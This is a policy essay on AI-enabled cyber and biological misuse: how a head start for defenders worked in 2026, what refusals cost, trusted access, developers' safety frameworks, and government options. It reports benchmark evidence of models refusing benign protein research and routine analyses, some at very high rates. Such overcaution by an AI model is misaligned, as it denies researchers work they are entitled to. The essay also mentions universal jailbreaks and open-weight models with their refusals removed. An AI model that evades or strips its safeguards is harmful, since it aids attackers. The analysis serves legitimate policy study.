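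Suppose, to use invented figures, that a freely available model would lead to 100 successful attacks a month. Once defenders start work, they cut that number by ten each month until it reaches zero.

| What happens | Attacks in total |
|---|---|
| The developer publishes the model at once, and defenders start then | 550 |
| The developer withholds it for five months, and defenders start at once | 150 |
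| The developer withholds it for five months, and defenders wait for the release | 550, all five months later |
| The developer publishes it at once, and wider access doubles the defenders' speed | 300 |

The last row represents the argument for openness, which is that defenders can use a published model too. In this example, they would have to work five times as fast to do as well as they would with a five-month head start.

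Helen Toner turned this kind of reasoning into a policy proposal in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025). She calls the gap between frontier models and widely available ones an "adaptation buffer", a limited time in which people know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare for it.

Toner opposes trying to keep dangerous capabilities from attackers indefinitely. Reaching the frontier costs more every year, but the cost of reproducing any fixed level of capability falls quickly. A task that needs a world-class computing cluster may run on a high-end gaming chip a couple of years later. She compares this to a world in which a nuclear bomb needed less and less uranium, until the traces in an ordinary plot of land were enough to make one and inspectors had to watch every landowner.

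In late August, Z.ai released GLM-5.3-flash, a cheaper version of GLM-5.3. According to *we have a year to fix security everywhere* (jyn, 2026), GLM-5.3-flash runs on hardware costing roughly $5,000 to $15,000, and by 4 September an outside group had published a copy with the refusals removed.

But Toner also criticises people who conclude that nothing can be done because restrictions eventually fail. She values the current practice of keeping new frontier models private, with open equivalents following months or years later. She suggests lengthening the buffer by modestly delaying wide availability and by forecasting dangerous abilities earlier. The buffer, in her view, begins when people can clearly foresee a capability, so it can be longer than the lag between closed and open-weight models.

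An earlier paper, *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024), likewise treats adaptation as a complement to restricting what models can do. But the two may also compete. The Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) raises the concern that efforts to keep models from bad actors could divert money and political attention from improving cyber defences. If that happened, the result would look more like the third row of the table than the second.

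### What Project Glasswing found and fixed

Some defenders clearly used the time to find and fix flaws. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update from 22 May, reports that about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity in their software. The internet company Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them of high or critical severity. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150, more than ten times as many as it found in Firefox 148 with Opus 4.6. One release from the security company Palo Alto Networks contained over five times as many patches as usual.

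These companies could repair their own products. Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, many of which depend on volunteers, and there the work slowed down at every stage. These are its figures for high- and critical-severity flaws:

| Stage | Flaws |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview's own estimate | 6,202 |
| Checked by security firms or Anthropic | 1,752 |
| Confirmed as real | 1,587 |
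| Confirmed as high or critical severity | 1,094 |
| Reported to maintainers | 530 |
| Known to have a patch | 75 |

Some of the 530 went to maintainers unchecked, at their request. According to figures quoted by the security site Openwall (2026), Anthropic's dashboard listed 97 patches for 1,596 reported flaws of all severities in 281 projects, or about 6 per cent.

In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier (2026) finds the low number of fixes strange and objects that Anthropic asks people to trust it without giving details. Anthropic explains that it was still early in the 90 days it normally allows before publishing a flaw, that it probably missed some patches, and that maintainers were overloaded. Some maintainers had asked it to slow down. Withholding details makes the results hard to check, but publishing details of unfixed flaws would have helped attackers.

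The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, puts confirmed fixes at less than 1 per cent of the flaws found. This figure probably understates the benefit, because it leaves out repairs that partners made to their own software, including Mozilla's 271. All these figures cover only about the first six weeks, so they don't show how many flaws remained when GLM-5.3 arrived three months later.

The main constraint had shifted from finding flaws to confirming and patching them. A serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average. Work went much faster where companies could change their own code. In three weeks, customers of an Anthropic code-scanning product used Opus 4.7, a generally available model, to patch more than 2,100 flaws. Those flaws may have been less serious than the ones Mythos Preview found, but the result suggests that defenders could have done much of the work without a restricted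 model.

### Who was left out

Project Glasswing's partners included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google and Microsoft, whose repairs also protect many customers who never used Mythos Preview. The Cloud Security Alliance reports that the project later added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries. But a commentary in Fortune (2026) notes that some American water systems and power distribution are run by under-resourced state and local agencies, which are less well equipped than the largest companies.

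Z.ai used this to argue for openness. Baptista and Chen reported that the company said open-source developers and smaller security teams should have advanced defensive tools too. An unrestricted model would help such teams find flaws, but many lack the staff to act on what they find.

Even a finished patch protects nobody until someone installs it. jyn considers installation the harder problem, because critical systems may need a technician on site or a staged update to avoid interrupting service. A power company that still runs Windows Server 2012 gains nothing from a patched version of Linux. *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk* (Chmura, 2026) reports that Anthropic itself has said securing critical infrastructure may take years.

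Chmura predicted in April that the most likely result was a temporary advantage for well-resourced defenders. She saw a realistic possibility that large AI-driven attacks would not surge in the first three months, and expected other developers to reach similar capabilities within a year. By June, the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, had issued a joint call to action. Uren reads this as a sign that the agencies no longer thought anyone could confine powerful hacking abilities to well-meaning users.

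### When a fix gives the flaw away

Fixing a flaw can also help attackers find it. In Epoch AI's experiment, GLM-5.3 used Mozilla's published fixes to attack Firefox. A head start that produces thousands of repairs therefore protects people who update quickly but, for a while, increases the danger to those who don't.

Developers normally limit this problem with an embargo, in which the few people who know about a flaw keep quiet until a fix is ready. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) presents Anil Madhavapeddy's argument that embargoes are becoming less effective because AI agents can build an exploit from scattered public clues. He wants developers to write and release fixes faster.

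A case in October 2026 showed how small a clue can lead someone to a software flaw. Dan Lorenc's team helped test fixes for PHP, a programming language that runs a large share of the world's websites. Lorenc first heard only that something was coming, but that night his team found the flaw using a frontier model and a prompt that amounted to asking for bad vulnerabilities in PHP. *The Hackening* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes his account. The team also had its own search software, but a capable attacker may have such software too.

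OpenAI has since published a five-stage plan, based on the PHP case, for handling flaws that AI finds. *AI-found bugs are expected to rise* (Zorz, 2026) reports that under the plan, a project's maintainers decide who learns of a flaw first. This may reduce leaks before a fix is out, but attackers can still study the fix afterwards.

### Black October

The PHP case was part of a wave of critical disclosures that people began calling "Black October". Researchers had used GPT-5.6 Sol, a closed OpenAI model, to find two flaws in PHP. The PHP Foundation rated both 9.2 out of 10 for severity and planned to publish the fixes on 21 October, but the embargo broke more than six hours early. Some sites, including the forum Something Awful, shut down to wait for the fixes, and 4chan stopped accepting posts.

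Amazon reported that attackers had been exploiting the bug since at least 17 October, four days before the planned release. The Internet Archive saw attacks soon after the announcement and briefly went offline. Its staff used Claude to write fixes for their older versions of PHP, tested them against simulated attacks run by models on their own machines, and had the site working again within a day. The bug was still there when the head start ended, though Mowshowitz also reports that it was 14 years old and that someone had noticed it in 2024 without anyone treating it as important.

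A wave of disclosures is a poor measure of harm. If defenders search harder and report what they find, the number of known flaws rises even when attacks don't. Lambert took reports of strain on emergency security teams as a sign that the system was working. Disclosures lead to harm when attackers exploit a flaw before users can fix it, as some did with PHP. On 29 October the cryptocurrency exchange Binance paused withdrawals amid suspicions that hackers had stolen billions. Lambert mentions this but cautions that cryptocurrency companies' long history of thefts makes them a bad guide to new risks.

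Lambert also noted an uptick in reported hacks during October. Reported hacks reflect harm more closely than disclosed flaws do, but they can also mislead, because one breach at a shared supplier can produce many reports.

It is also unclear how much of the uptick came from open models. Researchers found the PHP flaws with a closed model, and the attackers may have used any model or none. In other attacks, some criminals may have relied on cheap open models. Others may have used closed models through stolen or resold accounts, which they could have done even if Z.ai had never published GLM-5.3.

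Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic judged in September that GLM-5.3's weak safeguards significantly increased the abilities available to malicious actors, though they added that defenders could benefit too. They tested what attackers could do with the model but didn't measure how many were using it. The timing of the uptick fits the release of GLM-5.3 at the end of August, but it also fits other explanations, such as better attack software and criminals having had longer to learn how to use AI.

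### Would an open release in April have been survivable?

In early October, Lambert argued that GLM-5.3 had reached the level of ability that made people fear Mythos Preview, but that there was little public evidence of a change more than a month after Z.ai published the weights.

Lambert was responding to predictions he considered exaggerated. Rob Wiblin, host of the *80,000 Hours* podcast, had said in April that it would be "an actual disaster" if criminals or hostile states got the model. Anthropic had warned that the effects on economies, public safety and national security could be severe. Mowshowitz had predicted chaos from new exploits for almost all software, a warning Lambert found more reasonable. Lambert thought that people who feared open-weight models had in effect predicted that the current ones would cripple computer infrastructure, and that they were likely to be wrong.

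Lambert's critics told him that the AI safety community had never predicted a true disaster. On 30 October, he conceded that he should have defined "fine" more precisely and given more credit to those who had spoken of a new era of instability. He still distinguished between technology companies having to work much harder and public infrastructure failing. He thought the chaos had so far mostly affected people who run large digital services.

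Defenders had a head start before the mild autumn, so it doesn't show what would have happened without one. An attacker with Mythos Preview in April might have found many of the 271 flaws in Firefox before Mozilla did, and would also have had one of the strongest hacking models. By the time GLM-5.3 came out, closed models had improved. jyn scores GPT-6 Astra at 100 per cent on ExploitBench and GLM-5.3 at 54.4 per cent, so defenders with access to the best models had a large advantage that they would have lacked in April.

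Mowshowitz makes a similar point by comparing the PHP flaw to the year 2000 computer bug. That bug might have done serious damage if programmers hadn't spent years fixing it, but many people remember it as a false alarm.

But this reply can make the case for withholding a model impossible to disprove, if people take a calm autumn as evidence that the head start worked and a bad one as evidence that the danger was real. In April, in Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering*, Lambert had asked the more useful question of how much people could fix with months of private access, and what they would never fix.

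The results so far are mixed. Mozilla repaired hundreds of flaws, yet GLM-5.3 still broke into six Firefox versions released in September and October. Most of the open-source flaws Anthropic had reported had no known patch by late May. If patching stayed that slow, the head start can't explain much of the calm in open-source software, and Lambert's view that attackers face other obstacles becomes more plausible.

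Researchers could learn more by comparing software Project Glasswing covered with similar software it missed. If attackers with open-weight models had much less success against the covered software, the head start probably prevented harm. The comparison would need care, because Anthropic chose partners whose software was unusually important, and many of those partners already had excellent security teams.

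Other capable closed models went on sale during the same months, and attackers may need more than one autumn to make full use of GLM-5.3. Even a good estimate for 2026 might not apply to the next model, because its developer might have a shorter lead or withhold a capability for which nobody has organised anything like Project Glasswing. Toner also notes that new techniques could suddenly make already public models much better at hacking.

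### Why delay may buy less in biology

Five months is long enough to patch a browser and send the patch to millions of people. Many biological defences take longer. Toner suggests screening DNA orders, stockpiling protective equipment, expanding disease monitoring, and developing vaccines and antiviral drugs that work against many viruses. Governments could probably buy more masks within months if they had the money and suppliers had the stock. Developing a universal flu vaccine could take many years and might fail.

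If defenders in the earlier example needed five years instead of ten months to bring the attacks down to zero, a five-month delay would prevent about 16 per cent of them instead of 73 per cent. It would still spare people the first five months of attacks, which could matter a great deal if one attack might kill thousands. But when the model became public, attackers would initially succeed about 92 times a month, compared with 50 in the original example.

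Some cyber defences are just as slow, such as replacing old equipment in a power station. Biology may also have a longer lag, though nobody has measured it. In 2025 Toner thought biology's adaptation buffer had already begun, citing OpenAI's statement that its models were close to meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. Governments that took that warning seriously have had more than a year to prepare, several times as long as the head start Project Glasswing provided. For the slowest defences, refusals would have to keep the capability from attackers for years.

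## Should developers keep safeguards that rivals lack?

Developers have a good case for keeping safeguards on help that no unguarded model can match, but a much weaker one for refusing work that a downloaded model will do just as well. They also refuse a lot of harmless research, and they could stop doing that whatever their rivals do. The hardest problem is that safeguards will soon disappear if every developer relaxes its own because others have.

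### What refusals cost legitimate users

The most detailed evidence comes from biology. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić et al., 2026) gave 19 models the same 141 requests for help with protein research in May 2026. The requests come in sets of three, which ask for the same kind of work on different proteins. The "benign" protein is a harmless human one. The "borderline" protein comes from a dangerous microbe, such as the bacterium that causes tuberculosis. The "dual-use" protein is a toxin or comes from one of the most tightly controlled organisms. Each model received every request five times, and other models judged whether it had refused.

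Overall refusal rates ranged from 0.1 per cent for Meta's Llama 3.3 70B to 94.6 per cent for Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6. Weidener and colleagues also wrote 15 openly harmful requests that any careful model should refuse. The table gives refusal rates for eight of the models.

| Model | Benign | Borderline | Dual-use | Openly harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 91.5% | 97.0% | 95.3% | 100% |
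| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.6% | 96.2% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.5 | 57.9% | 51.9% | 87.7% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 33.3% | 91.5% | 100% | 100% |
| Grok 4.20 | 3.0% | 54.0% | 81.7% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 3.8% | 2.6% | 17.0% | 96.0% |
| GLM-5 | 0.4% | 0.4% | 8.9% | 73.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.4% | 1.3% |

The strictest model in the test was open-weight, so anyone who downloads it can remove its refusals. It also barely distinguished harmless proteins from dangerous ones.

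A cautious developer doesn't have to refuse so many benign requests. xAI's Grok 4.20 refused every openly harmful request and most dual-use ones, but only 3 per cent of benign ones. Anthropic's refusal rate for benign requests more than doubled between Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. The stricter model refused no more dual-use requests, because Opus 4.6 had already refused them all.

Weidener and colleagues score models by subtracting their refusal rate on benign requests from their refusal rate on dual-use requests, which puts Grok first. This scoring probably overrates strict models, because the dual-use requests describe legitimate research and refusing them may also be a mistake. For example, one request is for a protein that binds tightly to a bacterial toxin, which a scientist might need when starting to look for a treatment.

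Refusals do extra damage in automated research, where one refusal can halt a whole project. Legitimate researchers, like attackers, are then less likely to succeed with each additional request they need. If a project needed five benign requests and Opus 4.6 had a one-in-three chance of refusing each, independently of the others, only 13 per cent of projects would get through. The real figure would probably be higher, since a model that accepts one step is likely to accept similar ones.

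Wintermute et al. (2026) found a similar problem with longer tasks. They gave AI agents 61 routine analyses adapted from published studies and 46 fictional projects that resembled real research but concealed a biological hazard. Across 16 combinations of model and supporting software, the agents refused 7 to 74 per cent of the routine analyses and 1 to 62 per cent of the hazardous projects. Many combinations refused the routine analyses at least as often as the hazardous projects.

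Most of those refusals came from the provider's filters, which acted before the agent had started to reason about the task and so had little information beyond the task's subject. According to LatchBio's *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology*, GPT-5.5 refused 40 per cent of the routine tasks because of filters.

SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* reports far fewer refusals of harmless questions. Almost every model answered almost every harmless question in the test, and even the most cautious answered 75 per cent. Most of the questions that models wrongly refused were close to dangerous knowledge. Together, the three studies suggest that a biology student rarely notices the safeguards, while someone designing proteins or studying dangerous microbes may find some models nearly unusable. Some people in the second group are working on vaccines and treatments.

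In cybersecurity, the evidence that safeguards hinder defenders is mostly individual cases, such as Hugging Face's switch to GLM-5.2 during its July breach. Saxe argues more generally that restrictions deny defenders the best models while attackers get private ones. He finds it especially odd to restrict Mythos, which ran on its developer's own servers, where staff watched for misuse around the clock. He would rather spread AI among defenders as fast as possible, even if this sometimes lets attackers reach closed models. He thinks defenders had been far faster at fixing the flaws that frontier models found than attackers had been at exploiting new ones. But October's attacks on PHP began before the fix was out, which shows that defenders are not always faster.

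Uren also expects little benefit from forcing developers to add extreme guardrails. Both arguments are strongest where attackers have a good substitute. When Saxe and Uren wrote in June, GLM-5.2 was far behind Mythos Preview at building exploits, so wider access to Mythos would also have given attackers something new.

### Trusted access

Developers' main response to these drawbacks is trusted access, which means checking who a customer is and then relaxing the filters. This partly answers Uren's objection that developers can't tell a user's intent from a request. An identity check cannot prove good intent, but a hospital's security team is a safer customer than an anonymous account, and the developer knows whom to contact if something goes wrong.

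Anthropic offers Mythos 5.2, the less restricted version of Fable 5.2, on these terms, and OpenAI does the same with GPT-6 Cyber. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) also lists letting trusted users bypass its filters among the protections the company intends to maintain.

The arrangement works least well for small organisations. A bank can show a developer its registration, security staff and years of audits. A volunteer who maintains widely used software from home may have none of these, though that software may matter more than the bank's. Checking applicants also costs the developer money, which it recovers sooner from a large customer. A developer that wants to reach small defenders therefore probably has to subsidise them or accept weaker proof.

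Even those who qualify may not get access in time. A company that discovers a break-in at midnight needs a model that night. If it has not already applied, the obvious choice is an open-weight model, which requires no application.

As a partial solution, Saxe suggests getting the best models to the companies that supply security products. A small clinic would not need its own access to Mythos if its security supplier had it, but the clinic would still have to afford the supplier.

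Criminals also have reason to steal trusted accounts. They already use stolen access keys to reach ordinary closed models, and a key to a less restricted model would be more valuable. Developers can limit the damage by tying access to particular machines and continuing to monitor its use, although each check makes the programme harder for a small team to join.

### What developers' frameworks say about rivals

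OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have each published a framework for deciding how much protection a dangerous model needs. All three take rivals' behaviour into account, but in quite different ways.

OpenAI announced the most explicit clause in April 2025, in *Updating our Preparedness Framework*. If another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI writes, "we may adjust our requirements". It would first confirm that the risks had really changed. It would also announce the adjustment publicly, conclude that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards "at a level more protective". Fortune (2025) reported that critics objected to the clause when it appeared. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) said that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

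In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to reduce the risk from its own models to an acceptable level regardless of what other developers did. Its policy now separates what the company plans to do whatever its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following" the industry-wide recommendations "unilaterally".

Anthropic says it will maintain or improve its current protections on models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons. That commitment does not depend on what rivals do, but Anthropic can rewrite the policy containing it, and did so five times between February and July 2026. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post published alongside the February version, points out that Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise key commitments if other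 developers didn't adopt similar ones.

In an appendix to its policy, Anthropic promises to match or exceed its competitors' protections if all of them can make a strong case that they have contained catastrophic risk, and to delay its own models until it can. If Anthropic has a clear lead, it promises to delay until it can make such a case itself. These promises cover only models that could replace all its researchers and engineers at a competitive cost, or that seem to have dramatically sped up AI progress, so they offer little guidance on safeguards for less capable models that can already build exploits.

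Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) treats rivals as one of several considerations in deciding whether a model is safe enough to release. If similarly capable models have few protections, it says, "the marginal risk added by our external deployment is likely low". Others include how well Google's own protections work and how often related harms have occurred.

Google DeepMind's clause gives the company the most freedom to relax its safeguards, since it sets no minimum and doesn't require a public announcement. An open-weight rival makes two of OpenAI's seemingly stricter conditions easy to meet. If "more protective" means more protective than the rival, almost any safeguard qualifies if users can remove the rival's. OpenAI could also truthfully argue that relaxing its own rules hardly changes the overall risk, because attackers can already use the open-weight model. The public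 announcement is probably the most useful condition, because it lets outsiders check whether the two models are comparable.

*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, concludes that honesty about such constraints is better than promises a company won't keep. But GovAI worries that other companies will use Anthropic's change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

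### When every developer reasons the same way

In an invented example, suppose five developers have equally capable models and 20 of every 100 attackers start with each one. Suppose also that safeguards always work and that refused attackers look for a developer without them. If there is one, 60 per cent of the refused attackers switch successfully and the rest give up.

| Developers with safeguards | Attackers stopped, out of 100 |
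|---|---|
| 5 | 100 |
| 4 | 32 |
| 3 | 24 |
| 2 | 16 |
| 1 | 8 |
| 0 | 0 |

Once one developer has no safeguards, each of the others can truthfully say that its own safeguards stop only 8 attackers in 100. If all four of the others drop their safeguards for that reason, another 32 in every 100 attackers get help. Restoring the protection is then very hard, because the first developer to bring safeguards back stops only 8 of them while bearing the full burden of lost customers and annoyed researchers.

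The developer that started without safeguards would stop 68 more attackers by adding them while the other four still have theirs. Pressure on the least careful developer therefore achieves far more than pressure on any of the others, but a framework that compares each company with its least careful rival relaxes the requirements on everyone else.

Anthropic and Google DeepMind both recognise this. Anthropic attributes its change of policy to a collective-action problem, in which each company's sensible choice produces a result that none wants. Google DeepMind says in its framework that some protections benefit society much less unless the whole industry adopts them. Google DeepMind (2025) had already made this point about protecting weights from theft, since one company's precautions achieve little if a thief can steal an equally good model elsewhere.

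The example depends heavily on how many attackers give up. If only 5 per cent of refused attackers gave up, each remaining developer would stop one attacker in 100, and "symbolic" would be a fair description. The few known cases suggest that many attackers persist, but those cases wouldn't include people who gave up.

Real models also differ in ability, which strengthens the case for frontier developers to keep their safeguards. A company whose model has an ability that no unguarded model has is still in the top row of the table for that ability, and dropping its safeguards would make a large difference. By December 2026, GLM-5.3 had nearly matched Mythos Preview at building exploits, but open-weight models remained well behind at carrying out long attacks on networks. A developer could reasonably cite GLM-5.3 to justify relaxing some safeguards on exploit building, up to GLM-5.3's level.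 But GLM-5.3 is far from "comparable" in network attacks or biology, so it would not justify unrestricted help with either.

Anthropic already does something close to this with Fable 5.2. It passes flagged questions to an older model, so it withholds mainly what the newest model would add. As open-weight models improve, Anthropic could pass those questions to a more capable fallback model without removing the safeguards on Fable.

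A rival that lacks effective safeguards may also be another closed model. The Next Web reports that the nonprofit FAR.AI found hundreds of universal jailbreaks, prompts that bypass safeguards for many kinds of request, in xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. An attacker might prefer one of these models to a weaker open-weight one. But xAI and Google can fix their models, so the weakness may not last long enough to justify another company lowering its safeguards.

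Another argument against acting alone is that restraint moves users to less careful developers. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI's role in stopping rogue OpenAI agent* (2026) describes fears, prompted by the Hugging Face case, that American limits on cybersecurity work could drive customers to Chinese companies. Anthropic applies a stronger version of this argument to pausing development. It says that if careful companies stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and the careful ones would lose the ability to do safety research.

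That concern is serious for a long pause, but it applies less to refusing particular requests, because most customers never ask for an exploit or a toxin. Those who leave over a refusal may not bring a rival any revenue either, since they can run free weights on their own machines without paying the model's developer. Nobody seems to have published figures on how many customers have left over refusals. If wrongful refusals are driving away scientists and security staff, Grok's results in *RefusalBench* suggest that a developer could win many of them back without answering openly harmful requests.

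### Can an open-weight model carry lasting protection?

The collective problem would be easier to solve if open-weight developers could build in protection that kept working after a model was downloaded. Current open-weight models have little such protection. According to The Next Web, the nonprofit SaferAI found that GLM-5.2 refused none of its offensive cyber or dual-use biology tasks, while Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the cyber test. Strict refusals can therefore also obstruct the people who measure a model's dangers.

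GLM-5.2 declined most of the openly malicious requests in the US government's tests. SaferAI's tasks were presumably less explicit about their purpose. But anyone with the weights can train those refusals out, so lasting protection has to limit what the model is able to do.

Developers can try removing dangerous material from the training data. Casper and colleagues review several studies in which filtering greatly reduced what a model knew about biological threats, and report that filtered models are also harder to teach harmful behaviour from a few examples. One filtering method used less than 1 per cent as much computing as training the model, but it also removed many harmless documents. OpenAI's researchers found an attempt at filtering ineffective for gpt-oss, so whether filtering works depends on the details.

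Filtering seems to work best when the developer removes a whole scientific field. It has worked poorly for narrower topics and for general tendencies, such as toxic language or willingness to answer harmful requests. This limits its use for a developer that wants a model to help with vaccine research but not with weapons. A determined user can also supply some of the missing material by training the model further or putting documents into the conversation.

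Cybersecurity is harder still, because the same knowledge serves attack and defence. Moonshot AI's filtering of Kimi K3.1 Pro lowered its score on the company's hacking test by less than ten points. GLM-5.3's history suggests that filtering text may not be enough, because a model that learns by trial and error can acquire skills that its training data doesn't describe. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, Z.ai made the model by training its predecessor further, rewarding it for finding security flaws. The model's score for exploiting flaws more than doubled, although Z.ai had not aimed for that. A developer could leave out hacking exercises as well as documents about hacking, but some of the skill might still develop from ordinary programming.

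In tamper-resistant training, the developer tries to shape the weights so that restoring a dangerous ability through later training is slow or expensive. Casper and colleagues don't expect this to stop everyone, because enough further training on enough data can undo any model's safeguards.

Tamper resistance may delay most attackers only until somebody skilled restores a model's dangerous abilities and shares the result. Few attackers would bother if each had to spend $50,000 on this work, but one person can pay for it and publish the modified model, which everybody else then gets free. People already share thousands of models with their safeguards removed.

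Publishing a model's weights is irreversible, so in a staged release the developer first offers the model through its own service or to selected partners, watches for unexpected uses, and publishes the weights only if it finds nothing alarming. Z.ai did a short version of this with GLM-5.3. Axios reported that on 14 August the company announced it would hold back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its controls. Meanwhile, customers could use the model through Z.ai's service, and vetted security partners helped with the testing. Z.ai also published the model's hacking scores, which gave defenders some warning.

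The results were modest. The weights came out roughly on schedule, and in September Fasano and colleagues wrote that Z.ai had released the model "without meaningful safeguards". They work for a competitor, but other testers also met little resistance from the model. Two weeks is long enough to fix a few urgent flaws but too short for most organisations to prepare. A longer delay would have helped Z.ai's partners and its rivals' customers, but Z.ai might have lost sales to those rivals without getting credit for the extra safety.

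A staged release is also a useful safeguard only if the developer is willing to stop it. If Z.ai had announced in advance what result would make it keep the weights private, outsiders could have judged whether the delay was a real test. The Next Web reports that Z.ai published no safety framework for the earlier GLM-5.2.

### What governments can do

A government could try to solve the collective problem by imposing the same rules on every developer, but that is difficult when some of them are abroad. For example, on 12 June 2026 the United States used export controls to block worldwide access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic took both models offline until 1 July. Tech Times' *AI Export Controls Fail Their First Real Test* (2026) points out that Z.ai launched GLM-5.2 a day after the ban, and that no American export order could restrict a model anyone can download.

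Tech Times also describes GLM-5.2 as matching or approaching leading American models on the kind of ability that justified the ban. That was true of finding flaws but not of exploiting them. GLM-5.2 scored less than half as much as Mythos Preview on ExploitBench, so for those 19 days the ban withheld a level of skill at exploiting flaws that the Chinese model couldn't supply.

But the ban on both models withheld that help mostly from defenders who had qualified for them or were using them within the rules. Fable already had strong safeguards, and Anthropic gave only selected users access to Mythos. The ban could have prevented misuse by people who had found a way around Fable's safeguards or by dishonest trusted users, but there is no public evidence of how common either was.

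A more targeted option is to test models for dangerous abilities before release, while developers still have time to add safeguards. The White House has a voluntary framework for reviewing the cyber risks of certain closed frontier models, but The Next Web reports that it does not appear to cover open-source ones. That would leave out the models where early testing is most useful, because nobody can recall published weights.

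American testers have so far examined leading Chinese models only after the weights were public. CAISI (2026) completed its assessment of GLM-5.2 on 8 July, 22 days after Z.ai published the weights. Its report on GLM-5.3 came out on 17 September, when that model had also been free to download for more than two weeks. At the speed of the July assessment, testers could not have finished during Z.ai's two-week delay even with full access, though they could probably work faster if they prepared in advance.

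The US government can't require a Chinese company to take part in pre-release testing. The Chinese government could, but its rules are aimed more at political content and social stability than at catastrophic cyber or biological misuse, according to Graham Webster of Stanford, cited in The Next Web. China's president, Xi Jinping, has backed open-weight models while stressing human control over AI. An agreement by both countries to test their strongest open-weight models before release would address the problem better than a rule in either country alone, but each side would have to trust the other's testers with valuable weights.

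Governments can pay for better defences without anyone's agreement, and Uren thinks tighter security should be their priority. Repairing a security flaw protects against attackers using any model, including a downloaded one, whereas Anthropic's safeguards protect only against misuse of its own models. Companies have started some of this work. In June, OpenAI and the security firm Trail of Bits launched Patch the Planet, a programme to improve the security of open-source software.

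Public money would do the most good where no company has a reason to pay, such as for volunteers who maintain important software and for local water systems with few technical staff. Some of it could buy trusted access for organisations too small to get it on their own. But spending on defence isn't a reason to drop safeguards in the meantime, because replacing old equipment and training staff can take years, and attackers can use a new model on the day it comes out.
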